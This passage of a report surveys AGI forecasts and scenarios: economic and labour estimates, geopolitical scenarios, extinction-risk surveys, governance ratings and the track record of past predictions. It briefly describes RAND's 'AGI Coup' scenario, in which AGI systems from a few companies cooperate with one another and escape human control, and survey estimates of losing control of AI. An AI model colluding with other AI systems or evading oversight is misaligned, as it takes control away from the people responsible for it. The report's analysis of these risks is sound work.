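Other scenarios are about AGI itself. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) covers all three phases of the network's AGI study. The network consulted AGI leaders and ran a Delphi survey on governance, then produced five alternative AGI scenarios. The first two phases supplied many policies for the scenarios, but no agreed date for AGI.

A scenario can also start from a future that people might want. The Augmented Intelligence Summit's *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019) describes a fictional world for participants to explore at an event. AGI exists in this world, but people have managed it carefully. They have avoided building individual AI agents far more intelligent than humans and rely instead on general-purpose AI services that remain under human control. The organisers call the world plausible and aspirational, but not a prediction. It can help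 people discuss what they want from AGI, but it is not evidence that AGI will exist in 2045.

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* as a single chronological story, whereas the British scenarios were built from a table of combinations. Its writers drafted the first period, asked what would probably happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. Later they added a second, more hopeful ending that branches off from the same events.

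An author who writes events in order has to explain what each company does next month, and so will notice gaps that a table of scores can hide, such as where the electricity for a new data centre comes from. A dated story also makes many claims that can be checked, and a later section checks them. But every event depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can make everything that follows wrong. A planner who reads only this story also learns little about how a policy would fare if AI progress were slow.

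### Whether a scenario can be wrong

Scenario writers usually include a disclaimer that their scenarios are not predictions. The Government Office for Science also expects the real future to combine elements of all five of its scenarios. If so, almost nothing that happens by 2030 could show that they were wrong. High unemployment would fit Transformation Economy, low unemployment would fit Slow Burn, and anything in between could be a mixture.

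Readers can still reasonably criticise a set of scenarios if one of its stories contradicts itself or rests on a false claim about the present. They can also object if the set leaves out something important that people could have foreseen, such as a deliberate slowdown, or if every department that uses it ends up with the plan it already had.

Scenario reports often contain forecasts too, and those can be wrong. The office lists as a key finding that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated" towards 2030. In its Open Frontier scenario, however, many companies and countries compete at the frontier. If the office expects concentration, it considers Open Frontier unlikely, even though it says estimating likelihoods is outside the scope of its work. The Ministry of Defence also refused to assign probabilities in 2014, although it had done so in its previous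 edition, because they could be misleading and simplistic. But it still used the word "likely" throughout and highlighted whichever outcome its staff thought most likely, and these judgements were harder to check without numbers.

Giving a single probability to a whole story can mislead planners. If a story has ten events, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do, the probability that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Each extra detail makes the story less likely to come true, even though many readers find it more believable. A planner told that a carefully written scenario has a probability of 1% might dismiss it, although something broadly similar could be quite likely.

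Vivid details also make a story easy to mistake for a forecast. A journalist could report the market fall in Slow Burn as "Government expects AI crash in 2028", when the office included it only as a plausible reason for investment to slow. The title of *AI 2027* invites the same mistake. In the story, AI automates programming early in 2027, but by the end of 2025 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, put his median estimate for that milestone in late 2029, more than two years later.

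Governments could avoid much of this by assigning probabilities to the broad paths instead of the stories. The three capability paths in the British scenarios hardly overlap, so a panel could estimate the chance of each once the office had written clear rules for telling them apart. A department would then know whether it was preparing for something with a 5% or a 50% chance. The stories could stay as detailed, since nobody would treat the details as forecasts.

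The Government Office for Science recommends that departments also decide in advance what would make them change their plans. The share of businesses that use AI is a convenient measure. The office puts it at around a quarter in 2026, compared with about half in the Augmented Growth scenario and a majority in Transformation Economy. A department might write down now that it will delay any plan that depends on rapid adoption if the share is still below a third at the end of 2028. This would give it a clear reason to change course even if its officials had grown attached to one scenario.

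## Estimating the effects of general AI

Governments would need to estimate how AGI would affect jobs, armies and tax receipts even if they knew exactly when it would arrive. Many people have published such estimates, but they make very different assumptions about the AI involved, so their figures can look contradictory when they aren't.

### What an estimate takes for granted

Some estimates of the effects of AGI assume that it exists, and others assume a particular pace of AI progress. An unconditional forecast assumes neither and covers every future the forecaster thinks possible, including those in which AI falls short of expectations.

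*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the Forecasting Research Institute's most recent study of the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked the same people for both unconditional forecasts and forecasts conditional on the pace of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

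The median economist expects the economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, or by 3.5% if AI progress is rapid. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. The 3.5% figure is therefore their estimate for an unlikely scenario with superhuman AI, while the 2.5% forecast mostly reflects futures without it.

### Splitting a probability into its parts

Suppose a city is planning a metro line that would lose money if rush-hour commuting halved by 2050. AGI could cause that by taking over office work, but commuting could also halve because more people work from home. The city needs both routes:

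P(commuting halves) = P(AGI) × P(halves if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(halves if no AGI)

The city's planner uses the 40% chance of AGI by 2050 that the LEAP experts' answers imply. She thinks commuting has a 50% chance of halving if AGI arrives and a 10% chance if it doesn't.

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

She would get 20% if she forgot about working from home. Quoting the 50% on its own would make the risk look nearly twice as high as it is.

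Her colleague also arrives at 26%, but he thinks AGI is 80% likely and has only a 30% chance of halving commuting (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1). They agree about the metro until AGI arrives, when her estimate rises to 50% and his only to 30%. Comparing only their totals would not have revealed this disagreement.

The planner's 50% also depends on an assumption about when AGI arrives, because an AGI that arrives in 2049 would have little time to reduce commuting by 2050. LEAP's experts put about half of their 40% before 2039 and half after. If commuting had a 75% chance of halving after an early arrival and a 25% chance after a late one, the average would be 50%. A forecast that AGI would arrive sooner would then raise the estimated risk to the metro, even if the chance of AGI by 2050 stayed the same.

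### Work and growth

The medians below come from Karger and colleagues. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025. "AI experts" are the people from AI companies and AI policy.

| Group | Annual growth, late 2040s | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation, 2050 | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
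| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Growth of 3.5% is fast for a rich country, but the United States averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973. The economists' 2.5% is well above two official projections for the same period, 1.3% and 1.6%.

Convincing these economists that powerful AI is close would change their growth forecast only a little. If they give rapid progress a 14% chance and expect growth of 3.5% in that scenario and 2.5% overall, they must expect about 2.3% otherwise (0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × 2.3 ≈ 2.5). Medians don't average exactly this way, but the result is close enough to use. If they raised the chance of rapid progress to 60%, their overall forecast would rise only to about 3.0% (0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 2.3).

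Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was that firms take decades to make full use of a new technology, as they did with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. The historical argument is strong for 2030 but weaker for the late 2040s, because by then firms would have had nearly two decades with AI that outperforms people. Unlike an electric motor, that AI could also help firms reorganise.

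Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050. Economists expect labor force participation to fall from its February 2026 level of 62% to 55.0% if progress is rapid, and to 59.2% if it is slow. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million of 270 million American adults, which they round down. They treat everything that happens under slow progress as unrelated to AI. A world with rapid progress could also differ in other ways, such as more generous pensions, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

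The median forecasts are very uncertain. When the researchers combined the economists' individual ranges for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress, the middle 80% ran from about 45% to 65%. The top of that range is higher than participation today, while the bottom would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect manual and industrial jobs to shrink from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while white-collar jobs stay at about 20% and care and service jobs grow from 46% to 57%. The rapid scenario includes robots that can work in any home or factory, which helps explain why manual jobs shrink even though today's AI is far better at office work than at laying bricks. Superforecasters expect white-collar jobs to fall to 16%.

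### Why economic models disagree

Estimates from economic models vary much more than the survey's medians. Karger and colleagues review several estimates of AI's effect on total factor productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital. Daron Acemoglu considers only the adoption he thinks realistic in the near term and finds that AI adds about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel start from the tasks that GPT-4 could do with extra software and find that AI adds up to 1.3 points. Anton Korinek models an economy that already has AGI and finds that productivity could grow by more than 18% a year.

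Over ten years, Acemoglu's figure would make the economy 0.7% larger, and Aghion and Bunel's upper figure would make it 14% larger. Growth of 18% a year would multiply output by five. Each model describes a different AI, so these results don't contradict one another. Acemoglu's estimate excludes AGI, so it isn't evidence that AGI would hardly matter.

Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters usually disagree mostly about how capable AI will become. But Karger and colleagues find that their experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive. Both could be right, because people who build models assume in advance how capable AI will be, whereas the survey gave everyone the same three descriptions of AI and they still disagreed about its effects.

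### Why company leaders expect more disruption

In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear while AI created unprecedented wealth.

The American labour force is about 167 million people, about 4% of whom were unemployed at the start of 2025. An unemployment rate of 10% would mean roughly 10 million more unemployed people, and a rate of 20% would mean 27 million more. The low end of Amodei's range is therefore about as many people as the economists expect rapid AI progress to remove from the labour force by 2050, but he forecasts it by around 2030.

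The two figures measure different things, however. A bookkeeper who loses her job and looks for another is unemployed but still part of the labour force. If she stops looking and retires, she leaves the labour force and no longer counts as unemployed. Amodei's forecast of a few years of high unemployment and the economists' forecast for 2050 could therefore both be right, if most people eventually found other work.

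Amodei was also describing what AI could do, whereas the economists gave central estimates. Leaders of AI companies have the mixed motives discussed earlier, though warning of mass unemployment seems unlikely to help them sell a product to the public.

People lower down in the industry don't seem to share his view. The AI experts' median forecast for growth up to 2030 is 2.5%, the same as the economists', and their forecast for participation in 2030 is 61.1%, against the economists' 61.0%. The group of experts is small and mixes company staff with policy researchers, so its forecasts can't show what Anthropic's own employees think. They do suggest that working closely with AI isn't enough to make someone expect an immediate upheaval.

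### Power between states

Estimates of AGI's effect on world politics rarely include numbers. In a RAND study, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) assume that AGI is possible and will be transformative, then describe eight scenarios. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that people can. After reviewing the literature, they tested and revised the scenarios through 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign policy thinkers, including former policymakers. They chose the scenarios for the size of their consequences rather than their likelihood.

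| Result | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads.** The US and its allies adopt AGI quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals. | **The New '90s.** The US government controls development and decides who else gets access. |
| Its rivals gain | **Cold War 2.** China reaches rough parity, and both countries build AGI into their armed forces. | **Authoritarian Advantage.** AGI makes surveillance and central control work better, and China exports both. |
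| Both lose power | **The Wild Frontier.** AGI is cheap, so companies, criminals and small states all use it. | **The AGI Coup.** AGI systems built by a few companies cooperate with one another and escape human control. |
| Development halts | **The Corked Bottle.** After a serious accident, countries sign a treaty to restrict AGI. | **Mushroom Cloud Computing.** China fears falling behind for good and risks a war to prevent it. |

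Pavel and colleagues say the degree of centralisation is perhaps the most crucial factor. Their table gives only weak support for this, because every result appears in both columns. A planner who knows that one country leads still can't tell whether it will benefit, be attacked or lose control of its machines.

The assumptions under each scenario are more useful. If AGI stays expensive, only large companies and states can build it, and Cold War 2 becomes possible. If it becomes cheap, or thieves copy the leading models, the world moves towards the Wild Frontier. In the New '90s, AGI finds security holes more easily than it fixes them, so the American government takes control instead of letting its allies' companies spread the technology. A defence ministry can watch for each of these conditions before AGI exists.

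Some of the scenarios rest on conflicting assumptions. In Authoritarian Advantage, dictators finally get honest advice because AGI is loyal and presumably truthful, while human officials are afraid to tell them the truth. In the AGI Coup, AGI systems pursue their own goals. A Chinese leader who relied on AGI for advice would be trusting that it was loyal and not pursuing goals of its own. Pavel and colleagues also point out that Western thinkers once wrongly feared that Soviet central planning might outperform markets.

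The scenario names can also be misleading. In the Corked Bottle, a treaty has supposedly halted development, but the United States and China both evade it and keep funding AGI research. A government that planned for a real halt would be badly prepared for this scenario.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a later work from the American security think tank CNAS, also makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will arrive. It examines how AGI could shape competition between the United States and China. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but readers need another source for an estimate of how likely AGI is.

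### What AGI could mean for Europe

Negele and colleagues start from Europe's position, whereas the RAND scenarios treat Europe mainly as an American ally. They reviewed about 300 publications and sorted the claims about AGI's effects into two groups, one about economic and military strength and the other about power moving to individuals or to AI systems. Countries that use AGI well could automate labour, speed up research and outproduce their competitors. Their armed forces could plan better, field large fleets of autonomous weapons and launch more sophisticated cyberattacks.

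The evidence on Europe's starting position is firmer than the evidence on AGI's effects. Negele and colleagues report that in late 2025, Europe had about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75% in the United States. Its start-ups received 6% of global AI venture funding, and its models were six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones.

The faster AI improves, the more a lag of a given number of months matters. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a model that is a year behind handles tasks about a third as long as the leading model does. If it doubles every four months, a model that is a year behind handles tasks an eighth as long. Europe's AI could therefore fall further behind in what it can do even if its lag in months stayed the same.

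Europe has some leverage, most obviously because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But Negele and colleagues doubt that Europe could use this leverage freely without provoking its partners. They expect that unless Europe prepares, it will have to choose between depending on foreign AI and losing economic and strategic weight. They recommend that the president of the European Commission order a report on AGI preparedness with the standing of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness. Buying too much computing capacity too soon would also be expensive, which makes this request easier to defend, though asking for another report can look like a way to avoid a decision.

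### Extinction and other catastrophes

The most quoted estimates of catastrophic risk come from the AI Impacts surveys. In 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

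Wording affects these answers as well as the dates. Another group of respondents estimated the chance that people would lose control of advanced AI and that this would cause the same outcomes, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the probability of extinction from AI overall. Respondents probably found the more specific story easier to imagine. The 5% is best read as a sign that many researchers take the danger seriously, and it is a poor basis for any calculation that needs to distinguish 5% from 10%.

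The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had experts and superforecasters debate such risks for several months. These are their median estimates for AI by 2100.

| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |

The experts' 3% isn't directly comparable with the survey's 5%, because the survey's figure has no deadline and includes futures where people survive but lose all power. The experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument, with prizes for persuasion, hardly changed that gap.

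People have offered several explanations for the gap.

- **Selection.** Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone is more likely to make a career of studying it. This would raise the experts' average without any of them being dishonest.
- **Habits of forecasting.** Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about the next year or so, for which "things will stay much as they are" is usually a good answer. The same habit could mislead them about a technology with no precedent.
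- **Knowledge.** Experts may understand dangers that a generalist can't appreciate in a few months. But they may also know the arguments for catastrophe much better than the reasons why dramatic predictions usually fail.
- **Speed.** Superforecasters may accept that AI could do terrible harm but expect it to take longer than a century.

Some direct evidence supports the last explanation. In a follow-up, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group gave an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a 20% chance, and the sceptical group gave it 0.12%. For a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the groups gave 40% and 30%. The wider range of harms accounts for some of that convergence, but the sceptics clearly thought AI could cause severe harm.

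Disagreement about when AGI will arrive probably explains much less. In 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If both groups in the tournament had done the same, and extinction by AI required AGI, the chance of extinction given AGI would be 3.75% for the experts (3 / 80) and about 0.5% for the superforecasters. The ratio between the two groups' forecasts wouldn't change. This is only a rough check, because LEAP and the tournament had different panels, which answered four years apart.

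The gap may not matter for some decisions. A 0.38% chance of losing eight billion people means about 30 million expected deaths, which would justify a lot of spending on safety if the spending worked. The gap matters far more to a government deciding whether to stop AI development, because stopping would mean giving up the benefits.

### Estimating the benefits

Many AI researchers think superhuman AI could turn out either extremely well or extremely badly. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

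The economic benefits are the best-quantified effects. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' growth forecasts imply an American economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with $43.7 trillion in their unconditional forecast. The extra 25% is about as much as the economy has grown since 2016.

Much of the gain could go to people who are already rich. In the same scenario, economists expect the wealthiest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth by 2050, up from 71.2% in 2023. Everybody else's share would fall from 28.8% to 20%, so total wealth would have to grow by 44% for them to break even. If wealth grew in line with the economy, which would more than double, the other nine-tenths would have about 60% more than they have now, despite their smaller share.

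Economic output also leaves out some of the benefits that people most want from AI. If a free AI tutor replaced a $50 lesson and taught just as well, a family would be better off, but measured output would fall by $50. The rapid scenario includes AI that cuts years of research to months or days, but this was an assumption given to the respondents, not their forecast.

None of these studies estimates the probability that AGI will cure diseases or lengthen lives. The Millennium Project lists medicine, education, longevity and climate among the things AGI could improve, but doesn't estimate how large or likely the improvements are. Pavel and colleagues showed their interviewees a scenario called the New Renaissance, in which controlled AGI brings an era of discovery. It isn't one of their final eight scenarios, though two of those include rapid scientific progress. A forecasting panel could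 easily ask for the probability that life expectancy in Japan will exceed 95 by 2050, both with AGI and without it. Until one does, governments will have probability estimates for extinction but only qualitative descriptions of the best outcomes.

### Rating ways to govern AGI

Governments could change many of these outcomes by agreeing on rules. The Millennium Project asked its Delphi panel how effective five models of global governance would be and published the share of panelists who rated each one high or very high.

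| Model | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others that works with narrow AI systems to carry out the rules | 51% |
| A UN agency for AGI, with some tasks left to existing international organisations | 47% |
| A decentralised AGI that nobody owns, like the internet | 45% |
| The most powerful AI chips kept in a few centres under international supervision | 42% |
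| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% |

The order of the governance models means very little, because with at most 229 answers, each figure would have a margin of error of about six points even if the sample had been random. It is clearer that a model with hardly any central control did about as well as one that tightly restricts access to chips, so the panel had no shared idea of what good governance would look like.

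Participants agreed more about individual requirements. They rated what a UN agency should demand before certifying a country's licensing system, and 70% gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to requiring that both people and automatic systems be able to switch off an AGI that breaks its rules. Only 29% gave that score to continuous auditing through software built into every AGI. Some participants worried that an off switch could cause damage if an AGI ran something important, or could become a target for attackers. One of them suggested switching off parts of the system instead. Others objected that built-in auditing would do nothing about developers who ignored the law.

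These ratings are conditional forecasts. A participant who calls the UN agency highly effective is saying that it would work if governments created it. If she thinks it would have a 60% chance of working once created, but only a 10% chance of being created in time, she should put its overall chance of success at 6%. The ratings don't cover whether governments would agree to create it, and getting that agreement may be the harder part. Some participants doubted that the UN could enforce rules on AGI when it had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

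The requirements also apply only to non-military AGI. Military competition drives several of RAND's worst scenarios, so even a perfect licensing system of this kind would not rule them out.

### How an accurate date can come with the wrong effects

Suppose two forecasters, Rosa and Sam, both correctly predict that AGI will arrive in 2035. When it arrives, it can do 40% of the paid work in their country. Rosa expects employers to hand over a tenth of that work each year, and Sam expects a fiftieth.

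| By 2045 | Rosa | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done by AGI | 40% | 8% |
| Workers without a job, if half of those replaced find another | 20% | 4% |
| Workers without a job, if nine in ten find another | 4% | 0.8% |

The largest estimate of job losses is 25 times the smallest, although both forecasters were right about when AGI would arrive. Differences in adoption account for a factor of five, and differences in what happens to workers afterwards account for another factor of five. Even a perfect record of predicting arrival dates would therefore be no reason to trust either forecaster's estimate of unemployment.

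Policy affects both factors. A law that requires a qualified person to sign every tax return would slow adoption. Retraining can help people find new jobs. One study that Karger and colleagues cite found that an American programme for workers displaced by trade shortened their unemployment by more than three months and eventually paid for itself. In Korinek's model, wages collapse while productivity soars unless the government redistributes the gains. A universal basic income might matter more than retraining if Korinek is right, but only 37% of the economists in the survey supported one, while nearly 72% supported retraining for AI.

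Even after AI arrives, its effects can be hard to identify. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. By August 2026 they put the gap at 19%. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted the fall in youth employment but wrongly attributed it to AI.

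Officials' beliefs about AGI can also change its effects. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND crisis exercises in which a simulated national security adviser led participants through an emergency involving advanced AI. Their recommendations depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The same event could therefore lead to a treaty or an arms race, depending on which forecast officials had read.

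Forecasters could reduce this problem by asking about adoption separately. An economist who forecasts 3.5% growth might expect few firms to use AI, or might expect many to use it and gain little. Asking panelists to also estimate the share of paid work that firms will have handed to AI by 2035 would help distinguish these views, and planners could check the estimates long before growth figures for 2050 exist.

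## Checking forecasts against what happened

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2045. But people have been predicting general AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they named have passed.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they give. But good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose three people predict every morning for 100 days whether a ferry will leave late. It leaves late on 24 of the 30 stormy days and on 7 of the 70 calm ones.

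| Forecaster | Chance given on stormy days | Chance given on calm days | Well calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 31% | 31% | Yes | 0.21 |
| Wim | 80% | 10% | Yes | 0.11 |
| Xenia | 100% | 0% | No | 0.13 |

Vera is perfectly calibrated, because the ferry is late on 31 days out of 100, but her forecasts don't help a passenger decide when to leave home. Xenia is overconfident, yet she gets a better (lower) Brier score than Vera because she can tell a bad day from a good one. The score combines the two skills in one number, so anyone who wants to know which skill a forecaster lacks has to look at the individual forecasts.

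### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. An AI did so in July 2025. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems perfectly and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold.

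The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by then | Brier score | Score if AI had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Someone who tossed a coin | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

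The two groups' scores are close, although the experts gave gold nearly four times the probability that the other group did. Brier scores barely distinguish between small probabilities, which is a drawback when judging forecasts of rare events.

One terrible score doesn't prove poor calibration either. Someone who correctly gives 38 unrelated events a 2.3% chance each has a 59% chance of seeing at least one happen (1 − 0.977³⁸). The tournament has 38 settled questions, and people quote the Olympiad because it was a surprise. The Olympiad result counts for more because the same forecasters also underestimated AI on other questions.

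### The early predictions and the "20 years away" pattern

The best-known early forecasts set dates that were too early. Herbert Simon's twenty-year deadline passed in 1985. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. In 1950, Alan Turing expected computers to pass his test about 30% of the time by 2000. GPT-4.5 passed 73% of the time in 2025.

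In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some dating from the 1950s. They reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 they counted as expert predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage and that everyone should be much less certain about dates.

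They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life, so the theory fit the predictions poorly.

The comparison between experts and non-experts is based on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the dataset has no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column for how each forecaster reached their date, where "expert authority" meant roughly that the forecaster relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups because he gave reasons for some predictions and not for others. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

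Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation and counted predictions in a wider window, 10 to 25 years ahead. These made up 54% of AGI researchers' predictions, 47% of futurists', 27% of other AI researchers' and 13% of everyone else's. The saying "AI is always 20 years away" therefore describes the predictions of AGI researchers fairly well, but not those of AI researchers in general.

The likeness to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems, because failed predictions will always tend to have short horizons. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date within those 42 years. A prediction of "in a century" could not have failed by then, however bad the reasoning behind it.

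AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* uses an edited version of the same collection, with 65 predictions. The six made before 1980 stand out because they all put AI less than 30 years away, and the median for the whole set was 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Predictions made before and after 2000 otherwise look much alike.

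The early optimists weren't typical of their field. A 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie suggests that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014. It covered about ten times as many people as made the known public predictions of the time. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a date in public tend to name one about a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys, so the famous failed forecasts come mostly from people who had something exciting to announce.

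### Recent forecasts of AI progress, mostly too slow

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, debated them and revised them, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions. The probabilities below are the ones the two groups gave to the AI results that later occurred. For the three benchmarks, each is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one.

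| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% in such a table, because results should exceed their expectations as often as they fall short. Both groups were far below that. But better language models would raise all four results together, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

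The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better result on AI may therefore partly reflect a general habit of expecting progress in one's own subject.

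Across all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual couldn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

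People who expected rapid AI progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, mostly followers of the group AI Digest, who made predictions for the end of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
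| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters underestimated revenue most. The organisers had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but their forecasts would still have been too low with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

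LEAP's panellists missed by more on the same mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. The careers adviser and writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares their forecasts with what happened. He joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year early. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

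Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in one period, adding two points each period gives 10% three periods later, but doubling each period gives 32%.

The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. In December 2024, the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. If mathematicians confirm it, which could take several years, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025,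 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the advance, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus reports that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 came true. Those he lists mostly say that something would not work or would not arrive. Always predicting no change would get many such predictions right, and that rule also beat most individuals in the tournament. His record would be more informative if it were compared with the rule's score on the same 17 questions.

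Most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. Recent forecasters therefore underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities and revenue would grow, but were about right on how little it would change national statistics in the first few years.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027* is the most detailed forecast of rapid progress, and two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, have graded it. For each number in the scenario, they worked out how fast events had moved compared with the predicted pace. Overall, events in 2025 moved about 0.65 times as fast as the scenario predicted.

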